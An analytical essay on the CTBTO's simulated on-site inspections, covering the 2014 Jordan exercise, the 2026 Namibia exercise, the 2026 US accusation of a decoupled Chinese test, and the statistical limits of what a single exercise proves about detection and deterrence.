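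The timing favoured Maridia, because the team wanted to bring geoprobes to both polygons the next day. Maridia's representative now said permission for such heavy machines would normally take three weeks. When the inspectors asked to visit another location, he said the landowners did not want them there. In the end he delayed the geoprobes by only a few days.

If the explosion had been real, only about 2 per cent of the xenon-133 would have remained by 26 November, and each further delay of five days would have halved it again. The inspected state can cause such a delay by citing ordinary permits, without refusing access. In this exercise, the delay could weaken the evidence only if the control team chose to put less gas in the samples.

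Malich told his team that the obstruction suggested Maridia was keen to get them out of the area, and he concluded that they should move on to the more intrusive techniques.

Maridia also declared a restricted-access site at the quarry, citing security risks, soon after the inspectors had shown an interest in it. This was much more suspicious than closing a military base from the start. The team still took its soil gas samples at polygon 29, presumably outside the closed area or after further negotiation. The episode supports the National Research Council's argument that a closed site can help inspectors.

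### Missed clues and faulty equipment

Experts who spoke to Mackby were strongly positive about the exercise overall but listed several failures. Some inspectors overlooked obvious signs. The team underestimated how long it would take to reach some sites. It also spent time on places where nobody could have carried out a nuclear test, which a closer look at the available data would have shown.

A high-resolution camera failed on the first overflight, when inspectors most need pictures of the whole area. Some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and faults in other equipment delayed later flights. The experts thought the staff should have operated or tested the instruments more often during storage in Vienna. This matters because the organisation may have to send its equipment abroad at six days' notice after years without an inspection.

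The experts thought the team took too few samples, and the team needed longer than expected to find the iodine-131 at the quarry. The laboratory may have been part of the reason, as it processed three to five samples a day and the 2012 workshop had already identified it as a bottleneck. According to *Performances and lessons learned with a transportable radionuclide laboratory* (2015), it analysed more than 150 samples and field measurements in four weeks.

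The study of the fictional explosion's radioactive particles compared laboratory measurements of soil with gamma detector readings taken in the field for 17 substances. It found that the laboratory measurements were more sensitive and better suited to the time available. Relying more on field detectors would have reduced the laboratory's work, but the measurements would have been less sensitive, so taking more samples also requires a faster laboratory.

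Peter Sankey, a British nuclear weapons scientist who helped write the scenario, also noted a delay in uploading and processing data, but described "dramatic progress" since 2008. Carrigan regretted that the team had little time to use the many techniques available, partly because the inspection had been compressed.

### The evaluation and the plan for 2016 to 2019

On 10 November, before the inspectors reached the field, Oleg Rozhkov, the head of the commission's inspection division, said the exercise would prove that inspections were a viable deterrent (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan*, 2014). At the end of the exercise, the commission's head, Lassina Zerbo, declared that hiding a nuclear explosion was now hopeless.

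Walker, who led the evaluators, was more cautious. He judged in his preliminary assessment that the exercise had been successful "on its own terms" and had clearly improved on IFE08 and the build-up exercises. But he was not a complete outsider, having spent years in the programme.

The commission spent most of 2015 reviewing the exercise. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) describes a two-part workshop, held in Israel in April and Austria in June, with 141 participants from 33 signatory states, the secretariat and the United Nations. Seven expert meetings and an external evaluation team's report also contributed lessons.

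Several of the published lessons concern data handling. Thirty-three experts concluded that the computer system for storing and organising inspection data had to become more stable and easier to use, and had to match the way inspectors work. This fits Sankey's complaint, and the system matters because the search depends on combining results from many teams every evening. The secretariat also began reanalysing the raw data from Jordan to find faster ways of processing it, and gave signatory states access to the data.

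Other work revisited specific faults. In September 2015 the commission tested a modified arrangement of cameras and gamma detectors on an Austrian Black Hawk helicopter by flying over visible and radioactive targets whose positions it knew. This let it measure how well the equipment worked, which is difficult in an exercise where the inspectors do not know what there is to find.

The report also shows that IFE14 depended on loaned equipment. After the exercise the staff checked, repacked and returned more than 40 tonnes of it to the governments that had lent it. The commission kept some of the instruments for measuring radioactive particles and gas under new agreements, and took ownership of a mobile radiation laboratory that had been on loan since 2006. But it could not have sent the same 150 tonnes to a real inspection in 2016 without asking governments for help again.

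Another test that summer checked whether inspectors were available, which the planners had arranged in advance for Jordan. On 29 and 30 June 2015 the commission asked 94 surrogate inspectors whether they could leave for a fictional inspection. Sixty-eight replied, and 52 said they were available. The main reasons for not replying were an error in sending the form and poor internet connections. The commission considered the result satisfactory, but 52 is a thin margin over a team of 40, because the team needs the right mix of specialists and cannot include citizens of the two countries in dispute.

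The roster had nearly reached the size the staff had aimed for after Kazakhstan. At a conference in Vienna that June, the United States offered to let surrogate inspectors visit its former test site in Nevada to see what real nuclear explosions leave behind, which they could not see in Jordan.

The secretariat used these reviews to prepare an action plan for 2016 to 2019, with 43 projects on policy, operations, techniques, inspectors and infrastructure. Its targets included a roster of 150 trained surrogate inspectors and a nearly final list of equipment. A separate plan for 2016 to 2020 provided for increasingly large and complex exercises, starting with tabletop exercises and trials of selected parts of an inspection.

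The action plan also called for nearly completing the operational manual, a task that dated from 1996. By the end of 2015, delegations had gone through the draft three times, and the secretariat had prepared a new consolidated text for them to discuss.

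## From Jordan to the 2026 exercise in Namibia

The commission's third full simulation of an inspection, IFE26, began in Namibia on 10 October 2026, almost twelve years after the exercise in Jordan. When the commission accepted Sri Lanka's offer to host the exercise, in July 2023, it already planned to hold it in 2025, so Sri Lanka's later withdrawal explains only one year of the gap.

Money and equipment probably explain much of the rest. The commission paid only half the cost of the Jordan exercise from its own budget and borrowed much of the equipment. Money is still tight. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), signatory states adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 that did not increase, even to cover inflation.

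### Rebuilding between exercises

The commission aimed its smaller exercises at the parts of an inspection that had caused trouble in Jordan. It scheduled four weeks of trials of field team support, environmental sampling and data flow in Bruckneudorf, Austria, for September 2023. Its senior managers were to talk through an inspection at a tabletop exercise that December. A three-week exercise in Hungary followed in 2024, mainly to practise the more intrusive continuation period.

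The commission also has a permanent base for this work, the Technology Support and Training Centre in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where it stores, tests and maintains equipment and trains inspectors. After Jordan, experts complained that instruments sat in storage and were not used enough. In 2025 the centre held eight sessions in which 45 experts from 21 signatory states handled the inspection equipment. These sessions keep people familiar with the instruments, though a few dozen users a year is still light use.

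The number of surrogate inspectors had grown more clearly. After the Jordan exercise, the staff aimed to have 150 trained by 2019. At the end of 2025, there were 140 on the roster and another 96 in training, from 74 states in all. They took refresher courses, and 13 of them attended a course on report writing for inspection team leaders.

The operational manual, begun in the 1990s, was still a draft. The commission froze one version so that everyone would train for Namibia with the same text while governments continued negotiating the manual itself. In November 2025, ten experts from eight states made the first systematic comparison of the staff's working instructions with the draft manual.

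### Sri Lanka withdraws

The commission visited the countries that had offered to host the exercise, then recommended Sri Lanka. According to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, it wanted a large, fairly remote area with moderate relief and natural or man-made features of interest to inspectors. It also wanted local logistical help and a government firmly committed to the treaty. Sri Lanka ratified the treaty the same year. The plan was for more than 180 participants and about 120 tonnes of equipment.

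Sri Lanka's government was still preparing for the exercise on 2 January 2025, when the deputy defence minister chaired a meeting about the arrangements. The Ministry of Defence forecast in *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025) that hundreds of foreign delegates would bring in more than 10 million euros. In February, Sri Lanka told the commission's verification committee that it could not host the exercise.

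The commission gave no reason in its annual report. A new government took office in Sri Lanka in late 2024, but that government held the January meeting, so the change of power is not a sufficient explanation. Sri Lanka does not seem to have turned against the treaty either. On 25 February its foreign minister, Herath (2025), cited the 2023 ratification in *Minister Statement* as proof of his country's commitment to disarmament, but he did not mention the exercise.

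Namibia had offered in 2022 to host. The staff reviewed that offer and concluded that the proposed area, facilities and local support were still suitable. In May 2025 the commission authorised negotiations, and a small delegation visited Namibia in June. The Namibian cabinet approved the arrangement later that year, and a foreign ministry official described the approval to The Villager, a Namibian newspaper, as the end of a long process of negotiations. Namibia confirmed the arrangement in November, nine months after Sri Lanka pulled out and eleven months before the exercise was due to start.

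During those months the staff had to prepare before the Namibian government had given its final approval. Contracts for accommodation, aircraft and shipping had to wait for that approval. The experts writing the scenario planned to visit the area in October 2025 because they had to see the ground before choosing where to place the evidence.

Unlike an inspected state, a host can withdraw, apparently without penalty, and the commission then has to start again elsewhere. It lost only a year because a second offer was still open. Otherwise it would have had to invite new offers and visit new sites, and the delay could easily have been longer.

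The need for consent also narrows the range of hosts. The commission looks for governments that already support the treaty, and Kazakhstan, Jordan, Sri Lanka and Namibia have all ratified it. No nuclear-armed state has hosted a full exercise. The commission can choose difficult terrain, but the real government hosting the fictional inspected state has always wanted the inspection to take place.

### What the team could use

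*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik of the commission's staff, compares the state of all 17 inspection techniques across the three exercises. They expected 14 to be fully available for Namibia and three partly available. The table shows the techniques that had changed most since Jordan or were still incomplete.

| Technique | Jordan, 2014 | Plan for Namibia, 2026 |
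|---|---|---|
| Infrared and other imaging beyond visible light | At least partly used, with governments' help | Fully available |
| Gamma surveys | Fully used, with governments' help | Fully available |
| Radioactive xenon | Used, with governments' help | Fully available |
| Active seismic surveys | Partly used, with governments' help | Fully available, with a hired source of vibrations |
| Magnetic mapping | At least partly used | Fully available, with hired equipment for flights |
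| Argon-37 | Used, with governments' help | Analysis away from the site only |
| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Recording possible, but no means of processing the data |
| Drilling | Not used | A concept only |

The main improvement is that the commission depended less on borrowed equipment. In Jordan it could measure radioactive gas only because governments lent it the instruments. For Namibia it planned to use its own equipment or hire it. An aircraft sensor is easier to hire at short notice than to borrow from a government, which must first agree to lend it. Canada still agreed to supply two imagers that show the direction gamma rays come from, contribute towards shipping, and pay for a specialist in managing map data.

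Argon-37 was the exception. A mobile detector lent by China had made it possible to measure the gas at the base in Jordan. The commission ordered its own prototype in late 2024, but it was still being designed at the end of 2025. The lack of a detector mattered because argon-37 lasts much longer than xenon-133. Unless a government lent one again, samples from Namibia would have had to go to laboratories abroad. The delay would be tolerable, because argon-37 loses only about 13 per cent of its activity in a week. But the treaty gives preference to analysis on site, where the inspected state can watch, and more people must vouch for a sample that travels.

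A high-resolution camera had broken down on the first flight in Jordan, so the commission rebuilt its equipment for that flight. Up to four inspectors could now record sound, video and map positions at once, with a single device supplying the location. The commission also bought two generator sets for the base and five containers shaped to fit the decks of cargo aircraft. The seismic stations could now send their readings by radio or a similar link, so the team would have fewer long drives to collect data.

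The commission tested other methods near the Čachtice caves in western Slovakia in late 2025. Thirteen experts from seven states joined Slovak specialists and commission staff to look for signs of natural cavities underground. For the first time in the inspection programme, they used distributed acoustic sensing in an active seismic survey. In this method, an instrument sends laser pulses down an optical fibre laid on the ground and measures the tiny distortions caused by passing vibrations, so one cable can serve as a long row of seismometers. China gave substantial technical support. The team also measured natural electrical voltages in the ground, which moving groundwater can produce.

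### Six weeks in the Erongo desert

IFE26 took place in Erongo, a region on Namibia's Atlantic coast. CTBTO (2025) scheduled the field work from 10 October to 20 November. The Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) gives the start as 5 October, probably counting several days of preparation, since the staff had planned for up to seven weeks.

In the 2026 exercise, inspectors entered Namibia through the port of Walvis Bay and worked from a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. By 16 October they were searching an area of about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, according to Hartman (2026) in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. That area is close to the treaty's limit.

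About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, and the commission sent about 150 tonnes of equipment, the same as in 2014. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the equipment travelled by sea and by air. A ship cannot get from Europe to Namibia within six days, so at least some of it must have left long before the fictional inspection request. The commission had also shipped its equipment early for Kazakhstan. The new aircraft containers should help it meet the deadline in a real inspection, but the Namibian exercise cannot have tested this for the whole load.

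The staff set four objectives:

- test the parts of an inspection together
- show and evaluate progress since 2015
- check that older capabilities had survived
- find what still needed work before the treaty takes effect

The third objective matters a good deal because, after twelve years, many of the people who ran the Jordan exercise will have moved on or retired.

A group of experts from signatory states wrote the scenario, and others were to review it before it became final. The group had to choose several locations that would lead inspectors to use a wide range of techniques, predict what the inspectors would do each day, and prepare injects that could speed the team up, disturb its work or steer it. An inspection team that spent three weeks in the wrong valley would use few of its instruments, so the control team needs a way to redirect it. But the more often the control team does this,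 the less the exercise shows about how inspectors would find the site unaided.

Besides the inspectors and the inspected state, some participants played the states that had requested the inspection. Robert Floyd, the commission's head, told Kommersant that an international group had placed physical evidence and other objects on the ground, and that there was no nuclear material. The Namib Times reports that the exercise used artificially generated data and involved no radiation, explosives or real explosions.

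"Nuclear material" normally means uranium, plutonium or thorium, so Floyd's statement would still allow small sealed sources of radioactive xenon like those the organisers used in Jordan, while the newspaper's version would rule them out. If the newspaper is right, the laboratory in Namibia never had to detect a real radioactive gas from the scenario, and the seismometers had no staged explosions to record. The control team would have had to supply both kinds of evidence as artificial data. Mixing real and artificial data had already caused difficulties in Kazakhstan.

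The exercise area had plenty of natural radiation. It stretched from the Khan River to the Rössing mine, one of the world's largest uranium mines, and the Valencia uranium deposit. Uranium and the elements it decays into emit gamma rays and radon. Uranium atoms also split spontaneously at a very low rate, which leaves traces of xenon-133 in the soil. An inspector in Erongo therefore has to distinguish any suspicious reading from a high and uneven background, which is harder than it was in Jordan.

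Mining creates other false leads, such as fresh tracks, pits and steel pipes. The seismometers can also pick up blasting at a working mine, so blasts at Rössing may have been an unplanned test for them, as local explosions were in Kazakhstan.

Floyd did not say what the Russian experts in Namibia did. Before the exercise, the planners gave expected participation only by region. Of the 250 people, they expected 32 per cent to be commission staff, 25 per cent to come from North America and Western Europe, 10 per cent from Africa, and 7 per cent, or about 17 people, from Eastern Europe, the treaty's grouping that includes Russia.

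The commission expected about 80 ambassadors, officials and technical experts to visit towards the end of October to watch inspectors demonstrate how they gather and analyse evidence. Namibian ministries had sent a committee to Walvis Bay, Swakopmund and Arandis to explain the exercise to residents and to interest students in careers in nuclear monitoring.

The commission has not published the cost, and the only public figure is Hartman's N$150 million, perhaps US$8 million to US$10 million. This is well below the $20 million for Jordan and of the same order as the revenue Sri Lanka had expected, so it may cover only spending in Namibia and leave out equipment and staff time.

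### Results not yet published

The exercise was due to end on 20 November. By early December the commission had published neither a closing statement nor a first assessment. The latest detailed account, Floyd's interview with Kommersant, appeared four days before the scheduled end and covered the purpose of the exercise but not the team's findings.

The public therefore does not yet know whether the inspectors found the planted sites or what kind of event the scenario writers invented. There is also no public record of which techniques the team used in the field. Summers and Bramnik describe only what was available beforehand, and faulty cameras, bad weather and a slow laboratory had all upset earlier plans. The commission has not said how the two sides handled disputes over access.

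The delay is normal. The commission held its main debriefing about ten weeks after the Kazakhstan exercise, and the review of the Jordan exercise took up most of 2015. The commission's programme for 2026 and 2027 includes the review of IFE26 and a multi-year plan to have inspections ready by the time the treaty takes effect.

### An old accusation against China

While the commission was preparing for the exercise in Namibia, several governments began talking openly about nuclear testing. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

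Floyd replied to Trump's announcement within the day, without naming him. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2025), he said the commission's monitoring network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". That claim was too strong. According to nbcnews.na, a Namibian news site, he said at a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more. The treaty also bans much smaller explosions.

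The American accusation against China concerned this range. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its tests. A state decouples an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, where the gas has room to expand and pushes much less hard on the surrounding rock. In favourable conditions this can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. China denied the accusation.

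Floyd issued statements on 6 and 17 February, both of which appear in CTBTO's *Press Releases*. In the first he said that the network had not detected any event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear explosion. In the second he said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, on the day DiNanno named. They were far below the 500-ton level, and the commission could not determine their cause from those data alone.

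The official record neither confirms nor disproves the American claim. This looks like the kind of case the treaty's negotiators wanted inspections for, because remote instruments have recorded something too weak to interpret.

But an inspection in February 2026 would have had little chance of settling this dispute, even with the treaty in force and China a member. More than 2,000 days had passed, or about 59 half-lives of argon-37, so neither it nor xenon-133 would have remained in measurable amounts. Any aftershocks would have ended years before. A decoupled explosion also does less damage to the rock, so there might have been no collapsed chimney or crater.

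Inspectors could have looked for the chamber and for radioactive material on its walls. Some fission products last for years, and their proportions can show roughly when an explosion took place. But to use this evidence, the team would have had to find one chamber at a site where China tested nuclear weapons until 1996, then enter it or drill into it. China could have closed the surrounding area or denied access to the chamber. Finding nothing would not have proved that no explosion took place.

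If the United States had evidence in June 2020, that was the time to request an inspection, but the treaty gave it no way to do so.

The United States has been working on detection by itself. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which Americans set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test and learn to recognise such tests from a distance. Better detection could make an accusation more convincing and show inspectors where to start, but it would not give them permission to enter China.

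## What a simulated inspection proves

People who run or support the exercises say that they train inspectors and show that the equipment works in the field and the procedures fit together. They also say that inspectors would find a real violation, that the prospect of an inspection deters cheating, and that a working system will persuade the remaining governments to join the treaty. Each claim needs different evidence, and an exercise provides a lot about equipment but very little about deterrence.

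### Two verdicts on Jordan

When the Jordan exercise ended, Lassina Zerbo, then the commission's head, said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". John Walker, who led the evaluators, said that "on its own terms, the exercise has been successful". Both statements appear in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014).

The two men were answering different questions. According to Mackby, the exercise was meant to test whether the commission's staff could run the logistics, procedures and techniques of an inspection together. An exercise can succeed at that even if the inspectors never find the site. Zerbo's statement covers every explosion that anyone might try to hide, including those much smaller than the one in the scenario, those whose gas never reaches the surface, and those in countries that turn inspectors away.

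Ward Hawkins, who led the design of the scenario, told Mackby during the exercise that he thought it would show that it is possible to catch a state that breaks the treaty. A single success can support that modest claim, but not the certainty Zerbo expressed.

He also said that inspections had reached the same high level as the monitoring network and the International Data Centre. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had concluded that inspections lagged behind the network, although the Kazakhstan exercise had improved them significantly. The Jordan exercise narrowed the gap in equipment, but it could not provide the kind of evidence the network had from real tests. By 2014 the network had recorded three nuclear tests in North Korea, and no inspection team had ever searched for one.

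### One detection in one trial

The 2014 exercise in Jordan is the only full exercise with a published result in which the scenario included a nuclear explosion. The inspectors found the site. If inspectors would succeed in a proportion *p* of exercises like it, the chance of success in a single attempt is *p*. At 95 per cent confidence, the usual convention is to rule out a value of *p* only if it would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. One success therefore rules out only values below 5 per cent, so the result in Jordan is compatible with a team that would find the site, on average, once in 20 attempts.

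After *n* successes and no failures, the lowest compatible rate is the value of *p* for which *p*^*n* = 0.05.

| Exercises, all successful | Lowest detection rate compatible with the results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

To support a claim that inspectors would find at least 90 per cent of explosions, the commission would need 29 successful exercises in a row. It has held one every nine years on average since 2008, so this would take about 250 years. If each exercise cost $20 million, as Jordan's did, the total would be $580 million. If the Namibia scenario also contained an explosion, the lower limit would rise to 22 per cent if the inspectors found it and fall to about 2.5 per cent if they missed it.

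The 5 per cent figure is a lower limit, not an estimate. Someone who began by treating every success rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely would expect a rate of about 67 per cent after one success. Engineers who had already tested the instruments separately would have good reason to be more optimistic. The arithmetic shows only that the Jordan exercise should not have changed anyone's opinion much.

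It should probably have changed opinions even less than this, because the organisers wanted the inspectors to reach the site. A control team can steer inspectors who go astray, so a mediocre team may do nearly as well as a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that a good team would find the site in 95 per cent of exercises and a mediocre one in 80 per cent. An observer who initially thought the team equally likely to be good or mediocre would, after a success, raise the chance that it was good from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

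The Kazakhstan scenario contained no explosion, so the exercise tested whether inspectors would wrongly report evidence of one. They correctly reported none. By the same reasoning, that single result is compatible with a team that would report false evidence in as many as 95 per cent of cases without an explosion. Tossing a coin for each exercise would give the right answer in both one time in four.

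The results of the 1998 tabletop exercise in Snezhinsk should not be combined with Jordan's to make three successes out of three. The American and Russian teams took turns as inspectors, and each located the other's fictional explosion, but they worked from data that the other side had prepared and never had to find anything on the ground.

### The steps that nobody tested

The rate in this calculation is also not the one that matters most. For a real inspection to expose a violation, all of the following must happen:

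- The monitoring network, or some country's own instruments, must locate the event accurately enough.
- Thirty governments must vote for an inspection.
- The team must arrive while there is still evidence to find.
- Some of that evidence must be within the inspectors' reach.
- The team must search the right place.
- The instruments must detect what is there.
- Governments must accept the findings.

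If each of the seven steps in exposing a real violation had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, all seven would succeed 48 per cent of the time. The Jordan exercise mainly tested two of them, the search and the instruments. The scenario supplied the location and the vote, the control team supplied the gas, and the exercise ended before any governments considered the report. At 90 per cent each, the two tested steps would both succeed 81 per cent of the time, so a perfect record in exercises would overstate the chance of exposing a real violation.

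The National Research Council attached similar conditions to its own estimate for explosions above 100 tons. It based its confidence on the physics of explosions and experience with past tests, and relied little on exercises. It made the estimate before the Jordan exercise took place.

The commission could measure useful detection rates for some steps much more cheaply than by holding another full exercise. The field laboratory in Jordan analysed more than 150 samples and field measurements in four weeks. If a control team hid 59 samples containing radioactive gas among ordinary ones, and the laboratory identified them all, the result would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent for that step at the concentration used. The organisers could do the same with casings buried at known depths. A full exercise is better for finding out what goes wrong between steps.

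### Equipment, procedures and people

The best-supported claim is that equipment works in the field. Inspectors used real instruments outdoors for weeks, and some results did not depend on the scenario, such as the seismometers' recordings of local explosions in Kazakhstan.

The usual count of techniques, 10 in 2008 and 15 in 2014, includes some that the inspectors did not fully use. Summers and Bramnik grade each technique by how fully the team used it. By their assessment, the team in Kazakhstan fully used only four: finding positions, visual observation, still photography and listening for aftershocks. They describe the argon-37 measurements there as only a demonstration. In Jordan the team fully used eight techniques and partly used five, and the grade for the two radioactive gases lies between full and partial use. The grades don't measure whether the results were right. The organisers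 could check the results for buried pipes, because they knew where the pipes were, but they could not check whether the team would have collected enough gas from above a real cavity.

The sources disagree on the number of seismic stations in Jordan. Summers and Bramnik report 50, the full number planned, while Mackby, who was there, reports 18, just over a third of that. The higher figure may refer to the equipment available.

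A full exercise is best suited to testing whether procedures fit together. In an interview with IPS, Gordon MacLeod, who managed the Jordan exercise, compared an inspection to a car. Engineers can build the engine, wheels and brakes separately, but they cannot know the car will run safely until they assemble and test it. He added that an inspection is harder to test because it also depends on how people interpret the treaty and act on it. He called the Kazakhstan exercise a test drive around the block and the Jordan exercise a drive on the Autobahn.

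Like a test drive, a simulated inspection can reveal that parts of the system do not work together, but a system that works in one exercise may still fail in the next. What an exercise proves also depends on who chose the test conditions.

The exercises' value as training is harder to judge. The Kazakhstan exercise took about 6,000 person-days in the field, which Arms Control Today described as a sizeable fraction of what much larger inspection organisations do in a year. Participants in Kazakhstan and Jordan gained experience they could not have got in a classroom. But each exercise can train only about 40 to 50 people as inspectors, and because the Namibia exercise comes twelve years after Jordan, many of those trained in Jordan will no longer be available.

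Some of the people running the Jordan exercise thought the preparation had been insufficient. Research fellows writing in a CTBTO collection report that the leader of the control team thought more build-up exercises would have helped the inspectors. The leader of the team playing the inspected state found it hard to keep up with the data. An inspected state that cannot follow what the inspectors have collected can more easily dispute the results later.

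An exercise that trains inspectors is a poor test of them, because trainers help people who get stuck. de Silva (2025), in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, calls the exercises the most advanced form of training for inspectors. Summers and Bramnik say the Namibia exercise aims to demonstrate and assess the commission's abilities. These aims conflict, because the organisers have a reason to avoid failure in front of visiting ambassadors, but a proper assessment has to risk it. The commission could reduce this conflict by having the control team agree not to steer the inspectors during part of an exercise, and by publishing what happened.

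### How an exercise differs from an inspection

Oleg Rozhkov, who heads the commission's inspection division, promised that the Namibia scenario would be "as close to a real on-site inspection as possible", according to CTBTO. De Silva, who works at the Geological Survey and Mines Bureau, argues that some artificiality is unavoidable. The organisers choose the location and make arrangements in advance that a real inspection would have to complete within strict deadlines. They may relax the treaty's limits on the number of inspectors and assistants. Injects are necessary to keep to the scenario, but they partly change what the inspectors concentrate on. He warns that too many such departures could leave an unbridgeable gap between exercise and inspection.

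These departures do not all make the inspectors' work easier.

| What the organisers change | Likely effect on the inspectors |
|---|---|
| They choose ground that suits many techniques | Easier |
| They ship equipment and arrange permits early | Easier |
| They shorten the inspection to about a month | Harder, because there is less time to search and sample |
| They add gas or other evidence to the data | Easier if the signal is clear, harder if invented and real data conflict |
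| They redirect a team that has gone astray | Easier |
| They work with a host government that wants the exercise to succeed | Easier |
| They write the vote in favour into the scenario | Easier |

The shortened timetable is the best excuse for the inspectors' mistakes. A real team could search for up to 130 days, and might have found some of the clues that inspectors overlooked in Jordan. But extra time would not have helped with xenon-133, which would have kept decaying.

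According to the National Research Council, the planning and conduct of the Kazakhstan exercise did not follow the timeline of a real inspection. This is a serious limitation because much of the treaty's design depends on speed. The commission can practise a fast launch without a host country, as it did in Austria in 2012. It has not yet shown publicly that it can get a full load of equipment to another continent within six days.

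The most important difference from a real inspection is probably that the host cooperates. In Kazakhstan, Walker's team refused access, and the inspectors threatened to leave. The two sides reached a compromise by that evening. Both knew that a breakdown would waste an exercise that had cost millions of dollars and taken years to plan. The leaders of a country hiding a bomb programme would have no such reason to compromise.

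An exercise can teach inspectors how to argue with an obstructive official, but it cannot reproduce a government's withdrawal from a treaty. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

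Simulated inspections cannot produce a real vote either. In Jordan, the scenario began after the Executive Council's decision, and the organisers did not invent a vote count. Organisers could ask diplomats to play the Council, which would show what questions governments ask and how well they understand the evidence, but not how those governments would vote if an ally were accused.

A mock Council could be more informative after an inspection than before one. The commission could give the Jordan team's findings and Maridia's explanations to officials who do not know the scenario, and ask them whether Maridia broke the treaty. It could do the same with the findings from Kazakhstan, where a trailer, a tent and a borehole looked suspicious but no explosion had taken place. If the officials could not tell the two cases apart, better gas detectors would not solve the problem.

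### Why rehearse anyway

The organisers' best reply is that they have no alternative. Nobody can request a real inspection, and no supporter of the treaty would set off a nuclear explosion to practise finding it. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the drafting of the manual, made this point after the Kazakhstan exercise, when critics complained about its scenario.

This is true of an inspection as a whole, but not of all its parts. Scientists have used real rock to study questions that the exercises leave out. Carrigan and his colleagues pumped tracer gas into the chimney of an old American test to see how quickly it rose. Riedmann and Purtschert measured natural argon-37 and found that it could mislead inspectors. These studies were a better test of whether gas would be a reliable clue than the sealed sources used in Jordan. The case for inspections therefore rests on both experiments and exercises,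 and in 2014 Zerbo based too much of his confidence on the exercise.

Exercises also expose faults that planning on paper misses. No planner seems to have foreseen that dirty diesel would stop the generators in Kazakhstan, or that rodents would eat cables by the Dead Sea. And a document would not have revealed that the experts playing Arcania did not know some of the main duties of an inspected state.

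Failures in an exercise are also better evidence than successes of how a real inspection would go. A laboratory that cannot keep up when the organisers have chosen the site and shipped everything early will probably not keep up in a real inspection, but one that does keep up may still find a real inspection harder. The list of faults from Jordan is therefore more informative than the announcement that inspectors found the site. The shortened timetable is an exception, because a team that runs out of time in an exercise might have enough in a real inspection.

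The commission learns most from an exercise that goes partly wrong, which is awkward because it also wants to impress governments. Walker told Arms Control Today after Kazakhstan that the challenge was to make sure the lessons were "valid, learned, and embedded". The record since then is mixed. By 2026 the commission had filled the gap in measuring radioactive xenon, but it still had no field detector of its own for argon-37.

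Coxhead hoped the Kazakhstan exercise would help delegates move beyond what he called their "very theoretical way of thinking" about the operational manual. The exercise did give them practical questions to settle, but the manual is still a draft. An exercise can show delegates that a rule does not work, but they may still have political reasons to keep it.

### Deterring a cheat

Supporters argue that the inspection system would be useful even if no inspection ever took place, because a state would hesitate to test if it feared being caught. *CTBT on-site inspections*, a conference paper written shortly before the Jordan exercise, described the system as "on track to becoming a deterrent".

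A simple model shows what an exercise can contribute to deterrence. Suppose a state expects to gain *G* from a secret test and to lose *L* if an inspection exposes the test. Let *q* be the chance that governments send inspectors and *d* the chance that the inspectors then find convincing evidence. Inspections alone deter the state if *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *G*.

Exercises mainly provide information about *d*. If *d* were 90 per cent and *q* 30 per cent, the chance of exposure would be 27 per cent. Perfect inspectors would raise it to 30 per cent. If governments became twice as willing to approve inspections, raising *q* to 60 per cent, the chance would be 54 per cent with *d* still at 90 per cent. Exercises may also raise *q* a little, because governments are more likely to vote for an inspection if they trust the inspectors.

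The National Research Council acknowledges that some people doubt the treaty's Executive Council would ever muster the 30 votes needed to approve an inspection. It endorses an earlier American study, which argued that the possibility of an inspection deters violations whether or not one takes place, and that an inspection lets an innocent country clear its name. The deterrence argument is sound as long as a state considering a violation thinks an inspection is possible. It weakens each time the Executive Council declines to act.

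The Kazakhstan exercise suggests that an innocent country might not easily clear its name. Arcania had not broken the treaty, but what the inspectors saw there would have done little to reassure a government that already distrusted it.

A determined cheat can also choose its own *d*. The National Research Council points out that a state trying to avoid detection would test at a size it believed unlikely to be noticed. The explosion in the Jordan scenario was well above the size at which the council expects inspections to lose their effectiveness, so the inspectors practised on a test that a careful cheat would avoid. An exercise with an explosion of about 100 tons, muffled in a large cavity and leaking little gas, would better show the limits of inspection. The inspectors might well fail, but we would learn more from that than from another success.

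The historical record does not show how much the prospect of inspections deters testing. No country except North Korea has announced a nuclear test since 1998, and no inspection has been possible in that time. Something else must have restrained the others, perhaps the monitoring network, the political consequences or a lack of military need. North Korea has not signed the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service noted that opponents could point out that North Korea can block inspections simply by not ratifying.

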